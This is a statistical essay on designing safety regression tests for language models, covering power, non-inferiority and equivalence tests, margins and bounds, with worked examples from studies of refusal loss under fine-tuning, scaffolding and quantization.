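Observed power is also misleading because it increases with the observed loss. By the usual reasoning, a null result is more reassuring when power was high, so a candidate with an observed loss of 3 points (observed power 44%) should be more reassuring than one with an observed loss of zero (observed power 5%). Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

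Their conclusion has critics, but the disagreement has little bearing on this case. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) defends power calculations based on observed effects but concedes that they are often uninformative for a single test. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that power calculated after a study is not automatically invalid. That seems right when the calculation doesn't use the observed loss. A team that finds more discordance than it planned for should recalculate its power to detect a 5-point loss and report the lower figure. That figure describes the test the team actually ran and doesn't depend on which model did better.

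### A refusal probe and its detectable change

Analysts also go wrong when they treat the minimum detectable effect as an upper bound on the loss. A recent example comes from *Phantom Gains*, a study by Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) of how easily noise can pass for a change in a model. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on its own answers to mathematics problems. One version, called STaR, was trained on answers that matched the known solution, and another on answers that agreed with the majority of the model's attempts.

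They first used 10 prompts to test whether this training had weakened the model's refusals. The STaR version's refusal rate fell by 10 points, in line with earlier reports that fine-tuning can erode safety, but it did not fall steadily from one round of training to the next, which suggested noise. They then wrote 50 mild requests on subjects such as fraud, violence and self-harm, sampled four responses to each, and found that the effect disappeared.

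Even the larger probe was slightly too small to detect, with 80% power, the 10-point change that Xu and colleagues were trying to confirm. Four responses to the same prompt tend to agree, so the variance was 1.8 to 2.8 times what 200 independent responses would have given. They estimated that the smallest change the probe could detect with that power was about 11 points.

The researchers ran the 50-prompt probe three times on the same stored models, so any difference between runs came from sampling. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell, with 95% intervals where they had kept enough detail to compute them. Negative numbers mean refusals rose.

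| Run | STaR | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 (−6.5 to 8.5) | 11.5 (3.4 to 19.6) |
| 3 | 0.5 (−5.8 to 6.8) | 0.5 (−7.0 to 8.0) |

If Xu and colleagues had stopped after the second run, they could have reported a statistically significant loss of safety from majority-vote training, but neither of the other runs reproduced it. They decline to say whether self-training erodes safety here. They also warn that their scorer looked only for standard refusal phrases near the start of a response, so it would have counted a politely worded deflection as compliance.

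The detectable change doesn't support their claim that any change is smaller than roughly 11 points. Eleven points is the size of change that one run of the probe would flag 80% of the time, and it doesn't reflect what the runs found. In the second run, the observed fall was larger than 11 points, and the interval extends to 19.6. In the third, the interval for the same model stops at 8.0, so that run alone supports a tighter bound than theirs.

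Xu and colleagues' reasoning doesn't support their bound of about 11 points, but a bound near that may still be defensible if it comes from all three runs together. The average fall for the majority-vote model is 4.5 points. Assuming the first run was about as precise as the other two, the one-sided 95% upper bound would be about 8 points if the errors in the three runs were independent. It would be about 11 if the errors were entirely shared, which is possible because every run used the same 50 prompts. The correct bound is probably between the two, although the three results are so scattered that both figures are rough.

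*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026), a study of whether warnings about faulty tool results help AI agents finish their tasks, makes the same substitution. For one kind of fault, an agent completed 35 of 50 retail tasks both with and without the warnings; nine tasks succeeded only with them and nine only without. The paper describes this result as consistent with any effect below the minimum detectable effect of about 23 points. But the counts give a 95% interval of roughly −17 to +17 points, so the data support a tighter bound than the paper gives. The minimum detectable effect does not depend on the observed difference, which is why it was too small to serve as a bound in the second refusal run and is too large here.

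Hoenig and Heisey give an example with much higher power. A study observes a mean of 2 with a standard error of 1.03, which just misses significance in a two-sided test. The study had 97% power to detect a true mean of 4, but this doesn't show that the mean is below 4, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. A blog review titled *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey* (2024) defends the detectable effect as a decent rough gauge of uncertainty, but accepts that the confidence interval is much better suited to the purpose. Once the data are in, an interval usually takes no more work to compute, so there is little reason to use the detectable effect instead.

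### When design-point power is enough

Design-point power is still a reasonable way to plan a test. Hoenig and Heisey accept its use in planning but object to using it to interpret data. Lenth (2001), in *Guidelines for effective sample size determination*, works through a typical case, a blood-pressure study with 80% power to detect a reduction of 15 mm Hg. The size of effect that matters is a sensible starting point for deciding how many patients to recruit or how many prompts to write.

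The 95% worst-case miss probability is also less serious than it sounds, because it applies to losses too small to matter. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests a month, a loss of a hundredth of a point adds one unsafe response. A more useful worst case is the largest number of added unsafe responses that the test lets through on average. A 5-point loss adds 500 a month and passes the test 20% of the time, so the average is 100. This average peaks at 168, for a loss of about 2.9 points. More prompts do reduce this worst case, which falls to 67 with 1,546 prompts.

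The other argument is cost. To have 80% power to detect a 1.25-point loss, the team would need 3,957 prompts in each of its 20 conditions, 16 times as many as it has. If one run of an agent task cost $10, testing both models would cost about $1.6 million, compared with about $100,000 for the test designed for 5-point losses. A developer that changes its model every few weeks can't spend that much on each change. The cheaper test will catch most of the large regressions, and the team can save the expensive tests for the conditions where small losses do serious harm.

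This is a good answer to the criticism if the design point is the smallest loss that would stop the release. The team has then decided in advance to accept a loss of 2.5 points, so failing to detect one is not a failure of the test. The team still has to describe the pass as a detection claim, and make the bounding claim only with a method that can support it.

This defence is much weaker when the budget determined the design point. A team with the budget for only 100 prompts per condition may call its minimum detectable effect of 7.9 points a design point, but if a 5-point loss would change its decision, the test will miss that loss more than half the time. The defence also covers only one release, since losses that are tolerable individually can add up over a series of updates. It fails for the most severe harms. If a half-point loss is already too much, as with usable recipes for poison,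 the 248-prompt test would catch it about 8% of the time.

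## Bounding the loss under one condition

To claim that the loss in the Portuguese condition is below 5 points, the team needs a different rule for releasing the candidate. Before seeing any data, the team declares a *margin*, the largest loss it will accept. In the running example, the margin is 5 points, the same as the design point.

### Three release rules

The team could compare its result with the margin in three ways. It could release the candidate if the observed loss is below the margin. It could release it unless the observed loss is significantly above the margin (by more than 1.645 standard errors). Or it could release it only if the upper confidence bound, which is 1.645 standard errors above the observed loss, is below the margin. The table shows the largest observed loss that each rule allows, in percentage points.

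| Release the candidate if | 62 prompts | 248 prompts | 990 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| the observed loss is below the margin | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| no excess over the margin is detected | 11.6 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| the upper confidence bound is below the margin | −1.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

With an observed loss of 2.0 points on 248 prompts, the Portuguese candidate passes under the first two rules and fails under the third.

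The three rules give very different results in the extreme case from Zhang and colleagues, where the candidate has a true loss of 20 points, the margin is 5 and the standard error is 10. The first rule would release the candidate about 7% of the time. The second would release it 55.8% of the time, because it accepts any observed loss up to 21.4 points. The third would release it only if its observed score were at least 11.4 points better than the baseline's, which happens 0.083% of the time, or about once in 1,200 evaluations.

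The second rule adds the allowance for noise to the margin, and the third subtracts it. Under the second rule, a team can improve a bad candidate's chances by testing it on fewer prompts. A candidate with a true loss of 7 points passes 37% of the time with 990 prompts, 74% with 248 and 87% with 62. Under the third rule, a small test mostly hurts good candidates. A candidate with no true loss passes almost every time with 990 prompts, 80% of the time with 248 and 34% with 62. The 7-point candidate is slightly more likely to pass a smaller test, but its chance stays below 5%.

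The first rule does not account for noise, so if the true loss is exactly at the margin, it releases the candidate half the time, however many prompts the team uses. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate with a true loss of 2.2 points, just over the margin of 2, on 512 examples in a single condition. The first rule released it in 41% of trials, the second in 93% and the third in 3%. The gap between the second and third rules was wider with 32 conditions.

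### The non-inferiority test

The third rule is a *non-inferiority test*. It assumes that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and the team releases the candidate only if the data provide strong enough evidence against this. For the Portuguese result, the observed loss is 3.0 points below the margin, or 1.49 standard errors. A candidate with a true loss of 5 points would do at least this well 6.9% of the time, which is above the 5% limit, so the candidate fails the test.

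*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), a paper on comparing prediction models, gives the usual reason for accepting some loss, which is that a candidate may be cheaper, simpler or easier to interpret, and its score doesn't reflect these advantages.

The test's guarantee covers every loss at or above the margin. If the true loss equals the 5-point margin, the test releases the candidate 5% of the time. The rate falls to 1.6% at 6 points and 0.4% at 7 points, and it keeps falling for larger losses. Because the rate is highest at the margin, the team knows the worst-case error without knowing the true loss. The detection test has no such limit, since it misses the smallest losses almost 95% of the time.

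Both tests need 248 prompts in the running example because the same formula gives both sample sizes. They differ only in the threshold for the observed loss, which is 3.3 points for the detection test and 1.7 for the non-inferiority test. The detection test wrongly flags 5% of harmless candidates and misses 20% of those with a 5-point loss. The non-inferiority test seems better suited to safety, because it passes only 5% of candidates with a 5-point loss, although it holds back 20% of harmless ones.

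Zhang and colleagues point out that the 5% is the chance of releasing a candidate with a 5-point loss, not the share of released candidates that have one. If every candidate a team tests has a 5-point loss, the few it releases all have one too. With one bad candidate in five, as in the earlier example, the test releases 10 of the 200 bad candidates in every 1,000 and 640 of the 800 harmless ones, so 1.5% of its releases are bad, compared with 5% for the detection test. But it holds back 160 harmless candidates, while the detection test holds back 40.

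### Equivalence in both directions

An *equivalence test* checks that the candidate is neither much worse nor much better than the baseline. In the standard method, *two one-sided tests* (TOST), one test must rule out a loss of 5 points or more, and the other must rule out an improvement of that size. Running both at the 5% level amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. The Portuguese interval runs from −1.3 to 5.3 points, so it fails because its upper end is above 5. Drug regulators usually ask for a stricter 95% interval, which allows 2.5% error on each side.

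Equivalence is a natural claim for a compressed model, which is supposed to behave like the original. A safety regression test should normally be one-sided, because only an increase in unsafe responses is a concern. If the team is also worried that the candidate refuses harmless requests, it should measure those refusals directly.

The second requirement also reduces power. With 248 prompts and two equally safe models, the non-inferiority test passes 80% of the time but TOST passes only 60%, because TOST fails if the observed difference is too large in either direction. Reaching 80% with TOST takes 343 prompts.

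A loss can be statistically significant and still be within the equivalence margin. Suppose a test with 990 prompts measures a loss of 2.5 points, with a 90% interval of about 0.8 to 4.2 points. The candidate is almost certainly worse than the baseline, but the loss is within the 5-point margin.

### Choosing the margin

Medical regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) includes a close parallel to a safety regression test. A trial shows *non-inferior safety* if it demonstrates that a treatment does not increase the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. The sponsor has to decide in advance what amount is unacceptable, which is a medical judgement.

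American guidance focuses more on whether drugs work. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) covers trials that compare a new drug with an existing one, usually because a placebo trial is not an option. According to *The Non-Inferiority Margin*, an online guide, the FDA expects a sponsor to justify its margin in two steps. The sponsor first establishes how much better the existing drug works than a placebo, then decides how much of that benefit patients could acceptably lose.

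The same two steps work for a language model if the team treats the baseline's safety training as the existing drug. Suppose the baseline responds unsafely to 6% of the Portuguese prompts, and the same model without safety training responds unsafely to 46%. A loss of 5 points would give up an eighth of the 40-point benefit. If the rate without safety training were only 10%, the benefit would be 4 points, and with a 5-point margin the team could certify a candidate with no safety training.

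The margin should also depend on the size of the harm, for the reasons given for the design point, and on the baseline's rate. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found 4 of its 12 comparisons equivalent using a 2-point margin, chosen as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. The paper notes, however, that 2 points mean something different at 98% than at 70%. Under the European guideline, a preset margin may stop being appropriate if the comparator performs differently from what the sponsor assumed. If a team chose 5 points expecting a baseline rate of 6% and then measured 1%, it should set a new margin and collect new data, because the old margin could certify a candidate with six times the baseline's rate.

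### Tests that cannot see a difference

A badly made test is more dangerous when the team is trying to show similarity. The European guideline calls the ability to detect a real difference *assay sensitivity*. Poor measurement in an ordinary trial makes a drug look less effective, so the sponsor fails to show that it works, but in a non-inferiority trial it makes the two treatments look alike, so the sponsor is more likely to succeed.

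The equivalent fault in a safety test is a scorer that misses unsafe responses. Suppose the candidate's unsafe-response rate is 5 points higher than the baseline's, but the scorer misses half of all unsafe responses at random. The loss then looks like 2.5 points, and the candidate passes the 248-prompt test about 45% of the time instead of 5%. If the scorer marked every response as safe, any candidate would pass. Prompts so easy that both models always refuse them also make the loss look smaller.

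Researchers can check for this by adding a placebo group to the trial. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials, something is wrong with the trial. An evaluation team can do the same by running a model it knows is less safe, such as a version without safety training, through the same prompts and scorer. If the test scores don't distinguish that model from the baseline, the team shouldn't trust a certificate from the test.

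### A margin chosen afterwards

The upper bound on the loss in the Portuguese condition is 5.3 points. If a team saw this figure and then chose a non-inferiority margin of 5.5 points, the candidate would pass the test. Any result would pass if the team could set the margin just above the bound, so passing this way would not show that the loss is acceptable.

The upper bound is still valid, and Koobs and Koning (2026) argue in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that analysts should report it instead of a verdict. They observe that margins are hard to justify in practice, and that a test's guarantee applies only to the margin it used. A customer that can tolerate a loss of 8 points and another that can tolerate only 3 can both compare a bound of 5.3 points with their own limits.

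Koobs and Koning trace the idea to work by Westlake in 1976. Other statisticians then recast the problem as a test against a preset margin, a kind of test Lehmann had described in 1959, and regulators adopted that version. Critics say that reporting only a bound lacks the rigour of a test. They object that a test always rejects a margin derived from its own data, and that an identical repeat would reject the same margin only about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that neither point matters to someone making a decision, who needs to know how large the loss might be.

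A team should always publish its bound, but a release decision also needs a margin chosen beforehand, because the people choosing the margin are often the ones who want to release the candidate. Otherwise, they could accept a bound of 5.3 points just because that is what they got. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which studies what happens when evaluators replace the scoring model, derives its margins from the data, so it rightly calls them "exclusion bounds" and does not claim equivalence. It treats one replication as inconclusive because the bound was too wide, at 0.427 standard deviations.

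The confidence level needs the same discipline. At 90% confidence the Portuguese bound is 4.6 points, so a team that wanted a figure below 5 could get one by switching from 95% to 90%. A team that switches whenever it helps is working at 90% confidence, even when it reports 95%. Koobs and Koning address this with *e-values*, measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. The team computes an e-value for every possible margin and reports the smallest margin whose e-value reaches 20 for 95% confidence, or 10 for 90%. It may pick the level after seeing the results, and the error rate divided by the rate allowed at the chosen level (5% or 10%) still averages no more than 1. However, the bound at any one level is usually looser than a bound built for that level alone.

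### What certification costs

The 248 prompts are enough only if the candidate has no true loss. What the test has to resolve is the gap between the true loss L and the margin M, so the number of prompts for 80% power is

**n = (z₁ + z₂)² × d / (M − L)²,**

where d is the discordance rate, z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842, as before. The table applies this to a 5-point margin and 10% discordance.

| True loss | Certified with 248 prompts | Prompts needed for 80% |
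|---|---|---|
| −1 point (an improvement) | 91% | 172 |
| 0 | 80% | 248 |
| 1 point | 64% | 387 |
| 2.5 points | 34% | 990 |
| 4 points | 13% | 6,183 |

A candidate with a true loss of 2.5 points is well within the margin, but the 248-prompt test still holds it back about two times in three. Halving the gap between the true loss and the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed for the same chance of passing, and no number of prompts gives a good chance to a candidate whose loss is right at the margin. A team that expects a small loss should take that loss into account when choosing the number of prompts.

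In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) calculates how many items an evaluation needs, using discordance rates from 1,707 comparisons of real models. Each comparison is between a compressed model and its original on one task. The tasks, which test ability rather than safety, include MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), GPQA (very hard science questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning). The table gives the number of items needed for a margin of 2 points, first with paired data and then with the pairing ignored.

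| Benchmark | Median discordance | Items, paired | Items, pairing ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 7,727 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 2,671 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 7,233 |
| MuSR | 3.4% | 519 | 7,617 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 7,722 |

Although MMLU is the easier benchmark, it needs nearly three times as many items as GPQA because compression changes more of its answers. MMLU's requirement rises to 8,656 items at a 1-point margin and falls to 962 at a 3-point margin. These figures are medians. At the upper quartile of discordance, MMLU needs 4,005 items for a 2-point margin.

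Singh presents the figures as sample sizes for a two-sided equivalence test (TOST) with 80% power, but they are correct only for a one-sided non-inferiority test, which a safety team would usually run. With 2,164 MMLU items and no true difference, TOST would pass about 60% of the time, and it would need about 3,000 items to reach 80%. The figures also assume no true loss, so Singh describes them as minimums.

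Few existing evaluations are large enough to settle the question. Among the older comparisons in Singh's collection, 5% could be certified as equivalent within 2 points, 27% showed a detectable difference, and 69% were in neither group. Among the newer ones, all from a single vendor, 78% were in neither group. Two compressed versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model scored only 0.58 points apart on 1,000 GSM8K items, but they disagreed on 17.7% of the items, so certifying them as equivalent within 2 points would take 2,730 items. Singh also reviewed 16 published claims that a compressed model matches its original, and none had declared a margin in advance.

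### Clean results and rare harms

For severe harms, a team often hopes to see no unsafe responses. If the candidate's true unsafe-response rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance that n responses are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, this chance falls below 5% once n reaches 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495. A team that sees 299 safe responses out of 299 can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The *rule of three* approximates this upper bound as 3/n. Kaur gives exact bounds for larger sets, such as 0.57%, or one in 174, when all 520 responses are safe.

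This test is strict. A candidate with a true failure rate of 0.5% gets through 299 prompts without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% still fails the test about a quarter of the time. Allowing one unsafe response requires 473 prompts for the same bound. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, use the same kind of exact test to check whether a model's success rate on a dangerous task is below a threshold. They also give a version that checks results as they come in and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average if the capability is absent. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several well-known negative findings rested on too few trials.

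Kaur calls the limit of such evidence its *evidential ceiling*, the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between an acceptable and an elevated risk under a fixed testing budget. The most reassuring result possible is a clean one, with no harmful responses. Suppose the elevated harm rate is p and the acceptable rate is half that. To shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate, a team needs 458 clean responses if p is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't even double the odds in favour of the lower rate once p is below about one in 72,000, and a bigger benchmark is then the wrong thing to ask for.

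A more probing test can raise the ceiling. Kaur's example is an expert attack campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold toward the model being acceptable, as much as about 4,400 clean responses on a fixed benchmark for a harm with a 0.1% rate. These success rates are illustrative, and a real team would have to estimate them, starting with a model known to be unsafe. If the campaign would succeed as often against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one, its failure is no evidence that the model is acceptable. The campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert tries.

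### One model's rate and the change between two

The 299 clean responses bound the candidate's rate and therefore also the loss, since a candidate with a rate below 1% can't be more than 1 percentage point worse than the baseline. But if the baseline's rate was 0.1%, the candidate's rate could be almost ten times as high and still be below 1%.

Ruling out a smaller change takes far more prompts. Suppose that each model gives unsafe responses to 0.5% of prompts, with no overlap between the two sets, and that the team wants to certify that the loss is below half a percentage point. The discordance rate is then 1%, and the formula gives about 2,470 prompts. The number is large because both models contribute noise to the difference and the margin is only half the size of the 1% limit on the candidate's rate.

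A bound on the change in the rate of unsafe responses does not bound the rate itself. If 30% of the baseline's responses were unsafe, a candidate at 30% would show no loss and could receive a certificate. For severe harms, the team should set both a limit on the candidate's rate and a margin for the change. The limit protects users if the baseline was never good enough, and the margin protects them from a large relative increase that stays under the limit.

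### Exact, Hoeffding and normal bounds

The bounds on the loss so far have mostly relied on the normal approximation, which breaks down when unsafe responses are rare. If both models answer all 248 prompts safely, the observed discordance rate is zero, so the estimated standard error and the upper bound on the loss are also zero, which is not credible. The exact calculation for the same result gives an upper bound of 1.2%.

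Three methods give very different 95% upper bounds for the Portuguese result:

| Method | Upper bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 5.3 points |
| Exact, simple version | 7.8 points |
| Hoeffding | 17.6 points |

Exact bounds use the binomial distribution of the counts. For a single rate, the standard choice is the *Clopper–Pearson* bound. A paired loss is harder to bound because it depends on two unknown rates, the share of prompts that got worse and the share that got better. The simple version in the table subtracts a 97.5% lower bound on the second rate (1.9%) from a 97.5% upper bound on the first (9.8%). The result is valid but loose, and more elaborate exact methods can give tighter bounds.

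*Hoeffding's inequality* (1963) uses only the fact that each prompt's score lies between −1 and +1. It allows for the models disagreeing on every prompt, although here they disagreed on a tenth of them. The resulting bound holds for any sample size and also works for graded scores, but a 5-point margin would need about 2,950 prompts for an 80% chance of certifying a candidate with no true loss, 12 times as many as the normal approximation requires. In Zhang and colleagues' one-condition simulation, the Hoeffding rule released the harmful candidate in 0.4% of trials and the exact rule in 2.9%, both within the 5% target. The Hoeffding rule also rejects far more good candidates than the exact rule.

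Zhang and colleagues caution that a normal interval or a bootstrap interval, which comes from resampling the data many times, is not automatically a guarantee at a finite sample size. With several dozen discordant prompts, the normal bound is usually close enough for an ordinary harm. With fewer, or for a severe harm, the team should use an exact bound. The normal, bootstrap and exact methods all assume independent prompts. Kaur warns against putting the reduced sample size from the design effect into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a model that represents the families of related prompts directly.

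### When certification blocks a good update

The obvious complaint about non-inferiority tests is that they stop good candidates, and one of Zhang and colleagues' own experiments supports it. They trained small networks to read handwritten digits and required that accuracy on each of the ten digits fall by no more than 3 points. In the second round, the candidates averaged about 95.5% accuracy, against 94.8% for the baseline, but all of them failed certification.

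The test had only 35 to 37 examples of each digit. At that sample size, the general Hoeffding bound adds about 41 percentage points to the observed loss, so a candidate would have had to beat the baseline by about 38 points on every digit. That was impossible because the baseline was already right about 95% of the time. A power calculation beforehand would have shown that the test could not certify any candidate.

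Pairing is the easiest improvement to make, but a safety team shouldn't expect savings as large as those in Singh's table. In the running example, pairing requires 248 prompts, while separate sets would require only 279 for each model. A team can also score fewer responses. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proposes a certificate that needs labels only where the two models disagree, since the loss can't exceed the share of prompts on which their answers differ. For seven harmless updates to a classifier, that share was between zero and about 0.3%, so certification needed almost no labels. The share reached 31% among fine-tuned language models, and two models that write free text hardly ever give identical answers, so the saving there is likely to be smaller.

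A low disagreement rate is also the wrong target for an update that is meant to change the model's behavior. *Where Did the Update Go?* points out that the intended change alone can push overall disagreement above any small tolerance. The paper proposes that the developer commit in advance to the region of inputs that the update should affect. A margin on the net loss avoids part of this problem because it lets the candidate answer differently as long as it is not less safe on balance.

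Some failures come from a margin that is too tight. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Test?*, a guide for teams that test changes to software, warns that a very tight margin blocks most experiments and tempts people to remove the check, while a loose one lets harmful changes through. It advises starting with tests that only detect harm and adopting margins after a dozen or so experiments, once the team knows how much its measurements normally vary. That is reasonable for page-loading times, but when a harm is already unacceptable at half a point, the team can't wait for a dozen releases to learn what it should tolerate. If it can't run enough prompts for a defensible margin, Singh advises reporting the difference with its interval and not calling it certified.

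When certification fails, Zhang and colleagues would keep the baseline. The baseline's loss relative to itself is zero, so keeping it can never break the guarantee, and the team forgoes an improvement but causes no new harm. This is the best reply to the complaint, but it assumes that the baseline is still available and good enough to keep. If the candidate repairs a serious flaw, keeping the baseline continues to expose users to that flaw. The team may then decide to release the candidate anyway, and it should say that it has not ruled out a 5-point loss in Portuguese.

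## Defining the maximum loss across conditions

A passed non-inferiority test in Portuguese supports a claim about Portuguese only. The bounding claim covers all 20 conditions at once, so the team needs one number that stays below 5 points only if every condition does. This is the *maximum loss*, the largest true loss over a stated set of conditions. If C is the set and L_c is the true loss under condition c, then

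**L_max = the largest L_c over all c in C.**

The maximum loss depends on the two models and the set of conditions, not on the test. The largest loss the team observes is only an estimate of it, and tends to be too high because the condition that looks worst often does so partly by chance.

If the maximum loss is below 5 points, so is every weighted average of the losses. The reverse does not hold, as this invented example shows:

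| Harm category | Baseline unsafe | Candidate unsafe | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 20% | 10% | −10 points |
| Harassment | 9% | 8% | −1 point |
| Self-harm | 6% | 4% | −2 points |
| Weapons | 2% | 7% | 5 points |
| Average | 9.25% | 7.25% | −2 points |

The candidate is 2 points better on average, but its maximum loss is 5 points. The average depends on the weight given to each category, which the team can base on its traffic. The maximum does not depend on traffic, so a category with one request in a million counts as much as one with half of all requests. That suits severe harms but makes little sense for trivial ones. A team that sets a separate margin M_c for each category can instead compute the largest value of L_c − M_c and accept the candidate only if that value is negative.

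### How finely to divide the conditions

Suppose the weapons category consists of equal numbers of prompts about firearms and explosives. The unsafe rate stays at 1% for firearms and rises from 3% to 13% for explosives. Listing the two separately raises the maximum loss from 5 points to 10, although neither model has changed. Splitting a condition can't lower the maximum, because the loss of the merged condition is a weighted average of the losses of its parts. Adding a condition can't lower it either. A team can therefore get a low maximum by using a short list of broad conditions, so readers need the list to interpret the figure.

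*Safety Under Scaffolding* shows how much the division matters in practice. The study tested six models on four benchmarks, sending each question to the model directly and through three scaffolds. In *ReAct*, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the *multi-agent* scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first may then revise once. In *map-reduce*, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the answers. The benchmarks cover social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), agreeing with the user's opinions (sycophancy), and telling harmful requests from similar harmless ones (XSTest with OR-Bench).

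Here the candidate is the scaffolded model, and the baseline is the same model without a scaffold. The table gives the loss in points, averaged over the models, from 60,112 scored responses. Figures marked ≈ are estimated from other rates in the study. Bold marks results the study found equivalent within 2 points either way.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | **0.2** | ≈ 7.6 | ≈ 8.5 |
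| TruthfulQA | **−0.9** | −4.1 | 19.3 |
| Sycophancy | **−0.3** | −2.1 | −0.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | ≈ 5 | **≈ 0.5** | −8.4 |
| All four | **0.8** | **0.8** | 7.3 |

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both pass the equivalence test when the study pools the benchmarks, but only 4 of the 12 separate comparisons pass it. Of the other eight, four were losses of about 5 points or more, and three were improvements of more than 2 points, which also fail an equivalence test. In the eighth, sycophancy under map-reduce, the average hardly changed, but the estimate was too uncertain to establish equivalence.

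Dividing the results further, by benchmark and then by model, raises the maximum loss again. Map-reduce lowers scores by 7.3 points overall, by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA, and by 37.8 points for DeepSeek V3.2 on TruthfulQA. Some of this loss may reflect the test format, because map-reduce usually drops the multiple-choice options from the sub-questions. Restoring the options on a smaller set of questions recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of five models and none of it for the fifth.

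The multi-agent result on BBQ also hides two opposite changes. Accuracy fell by 16.9 points on questions whose passage contains the answer and rose by 1.8 points on questions whose passage does not.

A loss measured on one model poorly predicts the loss on another. Map-reduce improved sycophancy results by an average of 0.4 points, but that average includes a loss of 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and an improvement of 18.8 points for Llama 4. Conditions can also interact, so a candidate that is safe in Portuguese and safe inside a scaffold may still fail in Portuguese inside that scaffold. Testing every combination soon requires many prompts. Five languages and four harm categories make 20 conditions, and adding three prompt formats and two scaffolds makes 120, which would take 29,760 prompts at 248 per condition. A team that tests only some combinations can report the maximum loss only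 for those.

### Points, ratios and absolute changes

On BBQ questions whose passage doesn't settle the answer, map-reduce raised DeepSeek's share of biased answers from 2.7% to 28.9%, a loss of 26 points and a more than tenfold increase. A rise from 50% to 76% would also be a loss of 26 points, but only about a 1.5-fold increase. The team can use the loss in points to estimate how many more unsafe responses users will get, and the ratio to judge how much worse the candidate is relative to the baseline.

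Measuring loss in percentage points or as a ratio can change which condition counts as the worst. A harm that rises from 0.1% to 1% has become ten times as common, but its increase of 0.9 points will rarely be the largest across conditions. Ratios are erratic when unsafe responses are rare and undefined when the baseline has none. If a model goes from one unsafe response in 248 to three, its rate has tripled, quite possibly by chance. Measuring in points and setting much smaller margins for severe harms avoids most of these problems.

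Some evaluations report the largest *absolute* change, which ignores direction. In the invented table, that is the 10-point improvement for fraud. Like an equivalence test, this measure can be suitable for a compressed model, but a safety regression test must distinguish losses from improvements.

### Refusals in compressed models

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) used absolute changes to summarise a matrix of 51 rows, each pairing one model with one number format. Six rows are baselines, one for each model, and the other 45 are compressed versions. The models have up to about 7 billion parameters. Of the compressed versions, 34 use GGUF, a family of formats for running models on local computers, at precisions from about 8 bits per number (Q8_0) down to about 2 (Q2_K). The other 11 use AWQ or GPTQ, two methods of compressing to 4 bits.

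The study asked whether a developer can skip safety tests when a compressed model's quality scores hold up. In nine rows, the quality scores stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its score for similarity to reference answers rose by 8.5. A developer who tested safety only when quality dropped would have approved all nine.

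Kadadekar also gives the largest absolute change in refusals for each format, as scored by a judge model:

| Format | Rows | Largest absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.60 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.82 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.73 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.73 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.18 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.36 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.82 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.36 points |

"Compressed to 4 bits" would be a bad choice of condition because it would group Q4_K_M with AWQ and GPTQ. The maximum also depends on the scorer. AWQ is the worst format by the judge's scores, but GPTQ has the larger maximum on the study's direct measure of refusals, 68 points against 62. Q4_K_M has the same maximum as Q5_K_M, but Kadadekar rejected one of Q4_K_M's six rows, so the rejection must have been based on something other than judged refusals, which are all that this maximum covers.

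The 2.73 points for Q5_K_M are only the maximum observed across six rows, each based on a limited number of prompts. Kadadekar planned 468 safety prompts per row across four tasks. The direct refusal changes are all whole multiples of 1/220, which implies that 220 of those prompts tested refusal. A change of 2.73 points is therefore a net difference of six prompts.

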